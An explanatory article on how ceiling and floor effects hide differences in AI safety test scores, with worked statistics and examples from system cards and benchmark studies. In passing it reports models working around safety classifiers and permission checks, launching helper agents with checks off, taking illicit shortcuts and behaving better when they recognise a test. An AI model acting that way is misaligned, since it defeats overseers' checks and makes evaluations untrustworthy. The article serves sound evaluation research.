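# Ceiling effects and insensitive tasks in AI safety evaluations

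## What ceiling and floor effects are, and why safety tests have them

A safety evaluation tests how an AI model behaves when a request or situation invites harm, or how much harm the model could do if someone used it for that purpose. Developers run many of these tests on a language model before release and publish the scores, usually in a document called a system card. On some tests, the scores of quite different models cluster at one end of the scale, which can hide real differences between the models. Statisticians call this a ceiling effect when it happens at the top of the scale and a floor effect when it happens at the bottom.

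Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, reports two such scores. Anthropic sent the model single-message harmful requests about child safety and measured how often its answers gave no help with the harm. The rate was 99.90% without a system prompt and 99.98% with the one used on the claude.ai website, a set of instructions the model receives before the user's first message. The difference is smaller than the margin of error, so a reader could conclude that the system prompt does nothing for child safety.

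The company also ran long conversations in which another Claude model played a user who steered step by step towards a harmful goal. The model behaved appropriately throughout in 84% of conversations without the system prompt and 100% with it. On suicide and self-harm, the rates in long conversations were 60% without the prompt and 94% with it, compared with 99.30% and 100% for single messages.

The two scores may be nearly identical because the single messages were so blunt that the model would refuse them under any instructions. Or the system prompt may matter only later in a conversation, in which case the scores for single messages were equal because the behaviour was equal. The child-safety figures fit both explanations. A wider set of single messages, across 16 policy areas, gives some support to the idea that the child-safety messages were too easy. On that set, the harmless rate rose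 from 94.67% to 99.53% with the system prompt, so instructions can evidently change the answer to a single message when the model still has failures to correct.

### Items, traits and saturated tests

An intelligence test for adults produces a floor effect when given to four-year-olds. The children differ a good deal in ability, but the questions are so hard that most score at or near the bottom of the scale. This is why psychologists write separate tests for young children. A ceiling effect occurs when the questions are so easy that scores bunch at the top, and the test doesn't show real differences above that point.

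Each prompt, question or task in a test is an item. The score is meant to reflect a latent trait, which is a quantity that testers cannot observe directly. In psychology the trait may be intelligence, and in safety testing it may be a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Testers infer the trait from the answers, which provide little information about it when the score is near its maximum or minimum.

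*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) estimated such a trait for 77 language models from their answers to 1,000 hostile prompts. Sixty-seven of the models answered more than 95% of the prompts safely, and their trait estimates ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Two of these models had safety scores of 0.957 and 0.999, which look similar in a table, but their trait estimates were nearly five units apart. Some of that gap depends on the statistical method, because the estimate for a model with a single failure is based on very little evidence. But the raw counts also differ clearly, since one model gave 43 unsafe answers in 1,000 and the other gave one.

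A test is saturated when the best models score near the maximum and the differences between their scores could be due to chance. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses the word only in this sense. It calls a test stagnated when the best models are equally hard to tell apart but score well below the maximum, which may be because of noise or an insensitive test. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) uses "saturation" more loosely, for any loss of range among the models of interest, whether or not their scores are near a limit.

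### The two comparisons that suffer

Testers compare models to learn which is safer. They also compare conditions, the different set-ups of one experiment, to learn whether a safety measure works. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results where a floor effect limits both comparisons. The company gave four of its models tasks in simulated workplace software and recorded how often each took a destructive action, such as one causing data loss. It ran the tasks with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when to stop and ask the user.

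| Destructive actions (lower is safer) | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the confirmation policy | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| With the confirmation policy | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-6 Astra took no destructive actions even without the policy, so these tasks cannot show whether the policy restrains it from taking them. The other three models did take destructive actions without the policy, and adding it had a visible effect, making their results look like Astra's. Astra did make unauthorised transactions, in 6.8% of cases without the policy and 4.3% with it, so the comparison can measure a reduction there.

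The same thing can happen when researchers test a new method. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) compares a way of prompting models to reason about ethical questions with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The researchers tried it on two outside sets of probes, one for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and one for misconduct by AI agents. All four models had already saturated both sets. The researchers had registered this possibility in advance, and they did not count the lack of improvement against their method. That seems right, but the probes don't support the method either.

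### The two directions of safety scores

On a test of how a model behaves, a score at the limit of the scale makes the model look safe. That limit is 100% if testers count harmless answers, or 0% if they count misbehaviour. On a test of dangerous capability, a model with a top score looks dangerous, because a high score means it can do the harmful thing well.

Anthropic ran into the dangerous kind of ceiling when it tested whether a model could run a deceptive influence campaign on simulated social media. To measure ability rather than willingness, it used a "helpful-only" variant, which had reduced training against harmful requests. The variant scored 29.5 out of 32 on a voter-suppression campaign and 28.5 on one meant to inflame social divisions, compared with 23.5 and 26.0 for Claude Opus 5, an earlier model. The new scores fell in the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold,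 for models that can run such operations from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. Anthropic still classed the result as inconclusive, because the test no longer separated levels of ability near the threshold and its simulated users could not show whether real people would come to trust the model or change their beliefs.

A capability test also has a floor. If every model fails every task, the result looks reassuring, but a model that has partly developed the ability scores zero, the same as a model with none of it.

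Researchers sometimes reverse a scale, which makes it easy to misread. Spagliardi and colleagues include a multiple-choice test of biological knowledge relevant to weapons and code each correct answer as unsafe, so a high "safety score" on that test means ignorance. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) make a related point in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* OpenAI's GPT-5 may be less safe than the old GPT-2 because it is far more capable, while GPT-2 cannot produce a weapon design at all. An incapable model can therefore score as safe even if it has no tendency to refuse.

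A model that refuses everything can also get a perfect score on a test of harmful requests. To guard against this, testers add harmless requests, for which the best refusal rate is 0%. Anthropic's election test, for example, has 300 prompts that break its rules and 300 that do not.

### Why safety scores crowd the limits

Developers train against the behaviours they test. OpenAI uses an automated attacker, GPT-Red, both to train its models against prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model will read) and to measure the result. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood 96.23% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks and GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79%, which leaves a later model almost no room to score higher. Gray Swan, an outside firm, tested the same two models with its own collection of attacks, allowing up to 15 attempts per scenario, and estimated success rates of 27.0% against Sol and 8.5% against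 Astra. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because more attempts favour the attacker, but Gray Swan's test clearly left room to measure further improvement.

Ulurmak and Kurban treat this as a general hazard of optimisation, in which a safety metric can improve while the property it is meant to measure remains uncertain. Some of OpenAI's tests avoid the most direct form of the problem because the company wrote them after Astra's training ended.

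Serious misbehaviour is also rare. When Anthropic monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found cases where the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and a few where it launched helper agents with those checks switched off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored completions. A model that misbehaves once in 10,000 completions will usually complete a 300-prompt test without a failure. Test authors try to provoke the behaviour, so they should see it more often than ordinary users do, but it is hard to know beforehand how much more often.

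Scoring can also cause ceiling and floor effects. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks (standard tests) and found that 166, or 79%, rely mainly or wholly on two outcomes, such as pass and fail. Only 36 distinguish degrees of harm. With two outcomes, a firm refusal and a response that barely passes can get the same score. The line between pass and fail may also be in an odd place. In *Narration-of-Thought*, an automated grader recorded low refusal rates for Anthropic's models on a set of unsafe prompts because it counted responses as engagement when they pointed the user to support services without helping with the harm.

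Ceiling effects can remain even with a finer scoring scale. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) scored 24 models on 904 scenarios from 1 to 5, with 5 the best. They could distinguish 78% of model pairs across the whole test, but still found ceiling effects on harmful content and on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

Published prompts also become less useful as tests over time. A fixed set of attacks reflects what worked on the models available when it was written. Anthropic warns that such sets can give a false sense of security, since a model may resist familiar attacks but fail against new ones. OpenAI has retired two of its prompt-injection tests because recent models saturated them. For harmful requests, it has moved from its older standard tests to a deliberately hard set built around cases that its existing models handled badly.

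Attacks do not always become less effective with age. Anthropic's browser tests use attacks that first emerged in trials against Claude Opus 4.7, and these still succeed against newer models when extra safeguards are off. How much publication adds to the effect of age is also unclear. Prompts on the open internet can end up in training data, but Akhtar and colleagues found little benefit from keeping test data private. They studied 60 language-model benchmarks, found nearly half of them saturated, and saw saturation rise with age. Only four of the 60 were private, so the evidence on privacy is limited.

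### Other explanations of a flat result

A comparison can show no difference for several reasons, including a limit of the scale. The two models, or the two conditions, may truly be alike. Five Claude models gave harmless answers to between 99.67% and 100% of Anthropic's 300 rule-breaking election prompts, perhaps because all five reliably refuse requests of that sort. Akhtar and colleagues say that saturation can mean models have mastered the task, provided the test was a valid measure of it. Petrova and Burden say the ceilings in their own results may arise because current models handle harmful content well or because the scenarios need more work.

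Too few trials can also hide a difference, wherever the scores fall on the scale. In the long conversations about self-harm, without a system prompt, Anthropic recorded appropriate behaviour in 60% of cases for Mythos 5.1 and 54% for Mythos 5, each with a margin of 14 points either way. Neither score is near the floor or ceiling, but there were too few trials to tell whether the six-point gap was real.

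A test may also miss the behaviour that matters. Yu and colleagues found that 81% of the benchmarks they reviewed cover only known, predefined risks. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute tested whether models would sabotage safety research, and took the results as some evidence that the models would not. They added that a model might sabotage research only when highly confident of escaping detection, or in response to a trigger they had not tried. The test did not cover other kinds of sabotage, such as data poisoning.

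The last possibility is that the model recognises the test and behaves better because of it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a trial of Claude Fable 5.2 on a task with a tempting illicit shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but only 7% after peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. These figures are tentative because they come from a few days' work on a single task. But Fable 5.2 also cheated close to 0% of the time on nearly every other task in the benchmark, and then cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws. A floor of that kind could come from honesty or from recognising the test, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

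It is harder to say how often recognition matters in a developer's own tests. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which an automated judge connected the model's internal awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32% to 36% for three earlier models. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much that awareness changed the results, or in which direction.

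## How an easy or impossible task hides the effect of a condition

When a score doesn't change between conditions, a ceiling or floor effect is the easiest possible explanation to quantify. Testers can calculate how far the score should move if a condition changes a model's behaviour by a given amount, and how many trials they would need to detect that movement. On very easy and very hard tasks, the score barely moves, so they would need a very large number of trials.

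### The logistic curve

The calculation uses a curve that links a model's latent trait to its chance of passing an item. In a behaviour test a pass may mean a harmless answer, so a score of 100% makes the model look safe. If θ (theta) is the model's tendency to answer harmlessly and b is the difficulty of the item, the usual form of the curve is:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. A model whose trait equals the item's difficulty passes half the time. The curve is steep around that point and nearly flat at both ends. (Fuller versions also let the steepness, or discrimination, vary from item to item.)

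The gap θ − b, measured in logits, equals the natural logarithm of the odds of passing (the chance of a pass divided by the chance of a failure). A rise of one logit therefore multiplies the odds by about 2.718, whatever they were before.

Suppose a new system prompt raises a model's trait by one logit. On an item that the model passed half the time, the odds of passing go from 1 to 2.718 and the pass rate rises to 73.1%. On an item that it passed 99.0% of the time, the odds go from 99 to 269 and the pass rate rises to 99.63%. The same change in the model raises the score by 23 percentage points on the first item and by about 0.6 on the second.

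The chance that an experiment detects a real difference is called its power. For 80% power, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of trials needed in each condition is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates, and 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the normal-distribution values for the 5% risk and the 80% power. For the item at 50%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.2500 + 0.1966) / 0.2311², or about 66 trials. For the item at 99%, it gives 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0037) / 0.0063², or about 2,700.

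| Pass rate before | Pass rate after a one-logit rise | Gain in points | Trials needed per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73.1% | 23.1 | 66 |
| 80% | 91.6% | 11.6 | 139 |
| 90% | 96.1% | 6.1 | 272 |
| 95% | 98.1% | 3.1 | 540 |
| 99% | 99.63% | 0.63 | 2,690 |
| 99.9% | 99.96% | 0.06 | 26,900 |

With only 66 trials per condition on the 99% item, testers should expect less than one failure in each condition, and about 40% of such experiments would produce no failures in either. With 2,690 trials per condition, they should expect about 27 failures without the system prompt and 10 with it, which is enough to tell the two conditions apart. These figures assume independent trials. Repeated runs of one prompt tend to give similar answers, so a test with few prompts would need more trials.

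A test near its ceiling is somewhat better at detecting a decline in performance than an improvement. If a change made the model worse by one logit, the pass rate would fall from 99.0% to 97.3%, and about 1,000 trials per condition would be enough to detect the drop.

Impossible tasks hide effects in the same way, but at low pass rates. On a test of dangerous capability, where a pass means that the model can do something harmful, a one-logit gain raises a pass rate of 1% to 2.7%, and detecting that change again takes about 1,000 trials. If the pass rate starts at 0.1%, detecting a one-logit gain takes about 9,900.

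If Anthropic's two child-safety scores for single messages were exact, the system prompt would have cut failures from one in 1,000 to one in 5,000, a shift of 1.6 logits. But given the margin of error, the scores are consistent with the prompt having either no effect or a large one.

### How a ceiling can invent an effect

A ceiling can also create a false interaction, meaning that the effect of a condition seems to depend on something else, such as which model is taking the test, when it doesn't. Suppose testers give 200 prompts to two models, with and without a system prompt that raises each model's log-odds of a harmless answer by one. Model A goes from 100 harmless answers to 146, and model B goes from 198 to 199. A's gain is far larger than chance would produce and B's is not, so a reader could easily conclude that only model A responds to the system prompt.

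The prompt had the same effect on both models, but B gained less because it had almost no failures left to remove. A formal test would still seem to show that the effects differ. The two gains differ by 22.5 percentage points, nearly five standard errors, and most researchers would report a strong interaction.

In OpenAI's figures on destructive actions, GPT-6 Astra took none with or without the confirmation policy. The policy had none to reduce, so this result doesn't show that the policy works only on the three older models.

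Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, described this problem in memory research. In a hypothetical experiment, people recall less after 20 seconds than after five, and the drop is larger in one condition than in the other. The chance of recall indicates how good the stored information is, but nobody knows the exact curve that connects the two, so the larger drop does not necessarily mean that people forget faster in that condition. Loftus drew four plausible curves, all of which rise as the information gets better. Two of them preserved the difference in forgetting, one removed it and one reversed it.

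Only crossover interactions, in which the order of the conditions changes, persist under every rising curve. If a system prompt makes one model safer and another less safe, no change of scale can remove that difference. According to Loftus, knowing that the curve is S-shaped does not help, because it bends one way at the bottom and the other way at the top.

Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, point out that ceilings and floors are just one case of a broader problem, which is that equal changes on one measure can be unequal on another. On a 100 km trip, a driver who speeds up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but one who speeds up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. Both drivers speed up by 10 km/h, and neither speed nor time is near a limit. Wagenmakers and colleagues also surveyed psychologists, statistics textbooks and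 a year of articles in one journal, and found that researchers were mostly unaware of the issue.

Conversely, equal gains in percentage points can hide unequal effects. A rise from 50% to 60% is 0.4 logits, while a rise from 89% to 99% is 2.5.

Changing to logits does not remove every interaction. In peralice's trial, the line about a benchmark reduced Claude Fable 5.2's use of the illicit shortcut by about 1.9 logits and Fable 5.1's by only about 0.2, so the two models still seem to respond very differently. The interaction is not a crossover, so some other curve could in principle make the two responses equal, but it would have to be quite unlike the logistic curve.

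### Standard tests on bounded scores

Many experiments compare average scores instead of pass rates. Researchers then tend to use a t-test for two conditions and analysis of variance for more complex designs. Both methods treat a one-point difference as meaning the same thing everywhere on the scale.

Šimkovic and Träuble (2019), in *Robustness of statistical methods*, simulated experiments in which they kept the underlying difference between groups constant while moving the groups towards a limit of the scale. They repeated each simulated experiment 10,000 times. The measured difference generally shrank towards zero. With some types of data the confidence interval also narrowed, so the wrong estimate looked more precise. Analysis of variance missed real interactions and sometimes reported false ones.

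Floor effects can also mislead methods designed to provide evidence that two groups are alike. As the floor effect grew, a Bayesian t-test came to favour "no difference" for every type of data, even though the groups differed. A standard equivalence test made the same mistake for several types. A developer who wants to show that a new model is as safe as the last one would naturally use an equivalence test, but the test is least trustworthy when both models score near the limit.

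Wang and Li (2025) found in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression* that a ceiling can also make a test detect a difference that doesn't exist. They studied the paired t-test, which compares the same people (or the same prompts) in two conditions. In their simulations, the true averages were equal, but scores in one condition were 1.5 times as spread out. A ceiling cuts more off the high scores in that condition, so it lowers the average there more.

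With 100 participants, the test falsely found a difference in 18% of runs when the cap affected 10% of the scores in the condition with the narrower spread, and in 46% of runs when it affected 30%. The rate should have been 5%. With 500 participants, the figures rose to 63% and 99%, so collecting more data made the error more likely. When the spreads were equal, the rate stayed close to 5%. Wang and Li also simulated regressions in which the cap affected both the outcome and one of the predictors. With 100 participants and moderately correlated predictors, the standard method found a false interaction in 70% to 80% of runs.

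### Three experiments with crowded scores

*SimGuide* (Shah, 2026) shows how a benchmark stops revealing differences as models improve. The benchmark tests planning rather than safety. In its 47 tasks, an AI agent plans things such as travel and meetings for nine invented users. Shah gave three models several versions of each user's preferences, and an AI judge scored how well each plan respected those preferences, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

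The main version grouped the preferences by area of life, such as work or family, and included a rule for settling conflicts. Shah compared it with five alternatives, one of which added worked examples of the user's past choices. For each comparison, Shah calculated the smallest difference the experiment could detect with 80% power, and called smaller differences unresolved.

| | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
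|---|---|---|---|
| Average score with the main version | 0.710 | 0.828 | 0.954 |
| Tasks with a perfect score (of 47) | 2 | 8 | 35 |
| Gain from adding worked examples | +0.094 | +0.029 | +0.002 |
| Smallest detectable gain from examples | 0.078 | 0.047 | 0.017 |
| Comparisons resolved (of 5) | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The two comparisons that still worked for Claude involved versions on which it scored well below the maximum: 0.535 with no information about the user and 0.810 with a selection of the user's past decisions.

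Claude's detection threshold of 0.017 looks like the best in the table because most of the scores are identical. A power calculation based on the variation in saturated scores can therefore make an insensitive test look precise. As Shah notes, the number of perfect scores is more informative than the threshold in this case.

Shah attributes the shrinking benefit of worked examples to a lack of room for improvement. The results within each model give this some support, since the examples helped more on tasks where scores had more room to rise. But limited room may not explain the whole decline. When the scores are roughly converted to logits, although they are not pass rates, the gain still falls from about 0.5 for Llama to 0.2 for GPT-4o and 0.05 for Claude. Shah also suggests that a strong model can apply a stated preference without seeing an example. The benchmark cannot separate these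 explanations for Claude.

*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) had a similar problem in its experiment with 388 employees of the retailer Gap Inc. Half received training that presented Microsoft's Copilot as a "thought partner", and the other half received standard training in its features. Each person then wrote a response to three concerns about AI, which a language model graded out of 20.

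Of the 210 people who handed in a document, 68.1% got full marks. The average score was 18.1 with the partnership training and 17.3 without it, a difference that was not significant (p = .223). Farach and colleagues then compared the share of perfect scores, which was 77.0% with the training and 61.8% without. The odds of a perfect score were 2.07 times as high with the training (95% interval 1.12 to 3.83, p = .022), a shift of about 0.7 logits.

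The pass/fail analysis could well have found a real effect that the averages missed, even though reducing a 20-point scale to pass or fail normally loses information. With a pass mark of 20, both groups were in the range where a small difference in quality changes the pass rate a lot, while the averages depended heavily on a minority of weak documents.

But the evidence for this effect is weak. Farach and colleagues did not register the study in advance, and they chose the pass mark after seeing how the scores bunched. The result was also significant with a pass mark of 18 or 19, but not 17 (p = .131). In the partnership group, 55% of people handed in nothing, compared with 37% in the other group. Under worst-case assumptions about the missing scores, the effect on the chance of full marks could be anything from a fall of 10 percentage points to a rise of 31. The two groups also worked at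 different times of day.

Part of the ceiling effect came from the language model grader, which gave an average score of 17.3 on this task, compared with 11.8 from human raters. Stricter grading might have left room for a difference between conditions to show, although the human raters did not agree well with one another.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) encountered a floor effect in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They tested whether language models help novices do biology laboratory work with potential for misuse, so a higher success rate means more danger. They randomly assigned 153 people to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models, and gave them eight weeks. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without them (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks, a difference that was not significant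 (P = .759).

The trial could have missed a real benefit from the models because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them, a difference of about 1.1 logits. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, and a 73% chance of detecting one of 3. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, which is consistent with anything from a serious hindrance to more than double the success.

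The results were different on one task that more people completed, where the success rate was 68.8% with language models and 55.3% without (P = .059). Hong and colleagues also recorded how far people got, and the group with language models was ahead on 21 of 22 steps. In a model of overall progress, the probability of a real benefit was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

The count of 21 steps is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who reaches a late step must have passed the earlier ones. After seeing the results, the researchers also pooled the tasks and estimated that language models made success 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Together, the results suggest a modest benefit but do not establish it. The trial took place in the summer of 2025, so it does not show how much help the stronger models released since then would give.

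### Repairs in the analysis

A logistic model compares conditions in logits instead of percentage points. In the example of 200 prompts, it estimates a gain of 1.0 logit for model A (95% interval 0.6 to 1.4) and 0.7 for model B (−1.7 to 3.1). The false interaction disappears because B's interval includes A's gain. But B's interval also includes zero and a substantial loss, so the analysis only shows that the test gives little information about the condition's effect on B.

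The method also needs some failures. If a model has none in either condition, as with Astra's destructive actions, the data give no finite estimate of the shift. The logistic curve may also be wrong. For example, if a grader wrongly fails 1% of harmless answers, a perfect model will score 99%, and the curve will give inaccurate estimates of any changes near that level. Šimkovic and Träuble found that converting scores to a matching scale worked well for some continuous data, but that a logit conversion did not remove the bias from ratings with only a few levels.

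Censored-data models, also called Tobit models, are meant for graded scores that bunch at a limit. They treat a score of 20 out of 20 as "at least 20" and use the rest of the scores to estimate how far the hidden values extend past the limit. Wang and Li applied one to a memory test in which 96 people tried to recall 12 words on two occasions. A third of them got full marks on one occasion, and 42% did on the other. An ordinary paired t-test gave an average improvement of 0.18 words (p = .094), while the censored-data model gave 0.38 (p = .045).

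In the simulations of the paired test, the false-alarm rate of these models stayed close to the intended 5%. The simulations favoured the models, because Wang and Li generated the hidden scores from a normal distribution, as the models assume. They warn that the estimates may be less accurate when the scores are not normally distributed. Some versions of the models failed to produce an answer, including one that they tried on the memory data. The simulated caps affected at most 30% of the scores in the first condition, so the simulations are weak evidence about an experiment like the one at Gap, where 68% of documents had full marks.

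A censored-data model also assumes that the quantity being measured can extend beyond the ceiling. That is reasonable for a memory test with too few words, because some people could have remembered more. In a safety test, an AI model with a perfect score may have no tendency to misbehave in that situation, and a censored-data analysis cannot determine whether it has one.

Recording intermediate steps is more useful because it captures information that a pass/fail result omits. It helps most at the floor of a capability test, where one person or model may almost finish a task that another cannot begin. However, the steps have to be spread across the task and recorded during the experiment. Hong and colleagues set a milestone for each task in advance, but most came too late to separate people who had made substantial early progress from those who had made little. Progress is also a different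 outcome from success, since help with the early steps may not lead more people to finish.

No analysis can recover a difference that the tasks did not reveal, so it is better to choose the difficulty before the experiment than to correct for it afterwards. Shah estimates that detecting the small gain for GPT-4o would take about 130 tasks like those already used, but recommends using harder tasks instead.

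### Choosing the analysis after a null result

A researcher who finds no difference and then notices a ceiling can reanalyze the data in several reasonable ways. On a 20-point scale, they can also choose among several pass marks. Each further analysis is another chance to find a difference by luck, and the reported p-value does not account for the earlier analyses.

Šimkovic and Träuble describe a dispute in psychology over whether a ceiling had hidden the effect of a condition. In 2008, Schnall reported that people judged moral wrongs less harshly after seeing words related to cleanliness. Another team repeated the study and found no effect. Schnall replied that ratings in the new study were bunched at the top of the scale. Other researchers then tried a rank-based test, removed the extreme ratings, fitted a censored-data model and ran a Bayesian analysis. None of these analyses showed the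 effect, and a simulation suggested that the replication had a 70% to 84% chance of detecting one as large as the original. However, the researchers disagreed on how to measure the impact of the ceiling, and they chose their methods already knowing the result.

Researchers can avoid much of this by deciding in advance how to handle scores that bunch at the top or bottom of the scale. They can also check for bunching before they know which scores belong to which condition, so that the results cannot influence their choice of method. If they notice the problem only later, it helps to report every analysis they tried, as Farach and colleagues did with their pass marks. The pass/fail result from Gap is best treated as a reason to run a new experiment with a harder task or stricter marking.

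## How to tell that a test has saturated

To tell whether a test has saturated, testers have to compare the gaps between the best models' scores with the error in those scores. Two models that score 97% and 95% differ clearly if the test has 10,000 items, but with 100 items the gap could easily be luck. For this reason, Ulurmak and Kurban argue that no single raw score, however high, marks saturation.

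### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues turned this comparison into a number, the saturation index, which anyone can calculate from a published leaderboard. If s₁ is the highest score, written as a fraction, and s₅ is the fifth highest, the standard error of the gap between them is:

SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / m )

Here m is the effective number of items, which by default is the square root of the actual number. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives R, and the index is e^(−R²), which is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with its standard error. Akhtar and colleagues call an index below 0.01 very low, from 0.01 to just under 0.3 low, from 0.3 to just under 0.7 moderate, from 0.7 to just under 0.9 high, and 0.9 or above very high.

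Suppose the five best models on a 400-item refusal test give harmless answers to between 95% and 97% of the prompts. With the default m of 20, the standard error is √(0.0766/20) = 0.062 and R is 0.02/0.062 = 0.32, so the index is 0.90, or "very high". Counting failures instead, at 3% and 5%, gives the same index. If m is 400, so that all the items count, the standard error falls to 0.014, R rises to 1.45 and the index drops to 0.12, or "low".

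Whether this test counts as saturated therefore depends almost entirely on m. Akhtar and colleagues set m to the square root of the number of items because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. With the real counts, the largest benchmarks would have had tiny standard errors and looked unsaturated. Some discount is reasonable, since similar prompts repeat much of the same information, but there is no particular reason to count 400 prompts as exactly 20.

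But counting every item does not give a better label. Five equally good models with independent errors would typically show a gap of about 1.6 standard errors between first and fifth by chance. That gives an index of about 0.07, so the test would be labeled "low saturation" even though the models did not really differ. On Anthropic's 300 rule-breaking election prompts, the best and worst of five Claude models differed by one answer. The index for those scores is 0.94 by default, but only 0.37, or "moderate", when all 300 prompts are counted.

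Akhtar and colleagues checked how far their own results depend on these choices:

| Change from the default | Rank correlation with the default | Benchmarks that stay in the same bin |
|---|---|---|
| Top three models instead of top five | 0.92 | 48.3% |
| Test size ignored (m = 1) | 0.88 | 23.3% |
| Every item counted | 0.92 | 18.3% |

The order of the benchmarks barely changes, but most of the labels do. According to Akhtar and colleagues, most of the moves are to a neighbouring bin. Some are much larger, as the five benchmarks that they describe in detail show:

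| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth (points) | Index by default | Index with every item counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.09 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Math-500 | 500 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.90 | 0.77 | under 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.70 | 0.55 | under 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.40 | 0.22 | under 0.001 |

Math-500, LiveCodeBench and TruthfulQA each fall by at least two bins. The default setting also seems too cautious for large tests. Under it, the 11.4-point gap on Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions, is only 1.23 standard errors, too small to pass an ordinary significance test. The index is more useful for ranking many tests than for deciding whether a particular test has saturated.

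### Saturation and stagnation

The index measures only how close the best models' scores are, so it cannot distinguish a saturated test from a stagnated one, where the scores cluster well below the ceiling. It treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so the leading model is at the ceiling by definition. LiveBench has the highest index of the five benchmarks above, but its best models score only about 79%, which Akhtar and colleagues describe as stagnation. Anyone using the index therefore also has to look at the scores.

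Scores on a benchmark can stop rising well before 100% if some of its items are faulty. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many frequently failed tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. Evaluators have to inspect the failed items to learn whether the models or the items are at fault.

A stagnated test may become useful again. Akhtar and colleagues cite the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as a case where models clustered below the ceiling until a technical advance separated them. Scores on a saturated test have little room to rise, so testers who want to compare the best models need harder items. In safety work, stagnation and saturation also call for different conclusions about the models. If five models all refuse 79% of harmful requests, the test cannot rank them, but it does show that each fails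 to refuse about a fifth of the requests.

### The survey of 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues found an index of 0.7 or more on 29 of their 60 benchmarks, and 0.9 or more on 14. These counts include stagnated tests such as LiveBench.

Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be in the high group, which included 42.9% of those released in the previous 24 months and 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. This trend was not statistically significant by itself. In a regression that included many properties, age and the number of items had the most consistent effects. Benchmarks with many citations also scored higher on the index, but this link was no longer significant after adjusting for age.

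The effect of test size is partly built into the formula. If the refusal test above had 40,000 items instead of 400, with the same scores of 97% and 95%, its index would fall from 0.90 to 0.35. Larger tests do measure more finely, but the regression adds little evidence for this because the index is calculated on that assumption.

In their conference slides, Akhtar and colleagues list private test sets among the things that have "no protective effect". But their survey included only four private benchmarks, so this null result also comes from an insensitive comparison.

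Multiple-choice and other closed-format benchmarks (28) saturated about as much as open-ended ones (31). Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months newer on average. Expert-written benchmarks scored lower on the saturation index than others of similar age, which may be the most useful finding for people designing new tests.

It is unclear how much of this applies to safety tests, and the finding that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated is not an estimate for them. Most of the 60 benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning, programming and other capabilities, so a high score indicates ability rather than safety. Only AIR-Bench, which is based on risk categories from regulations and company policies, is clearly a safety test. The survey also left out benchmarks without a reasonably current public leaderboard, and many of the tests in system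 cards are private to one developer.

### Checks on the scores themselves

In research on health questionnaires, a simpler check is to count how many people get the best or worst possible score. *Establishing anchor-based minimal important change values for the functional independence measure*, a study of older patients with spinal fractures, follows earlier work in reporting a ceiling or floor effect when more than 15% of patients are at the limit. The exact threshold is a convention. *Responsiveness and convergent validity of QLU-C10D and EQ-5D-3L* puts it at 15% to 20%, and *Reliability and validity of the Arabic version of the Early Onset Scoliosis* questionnaire uses 30%.

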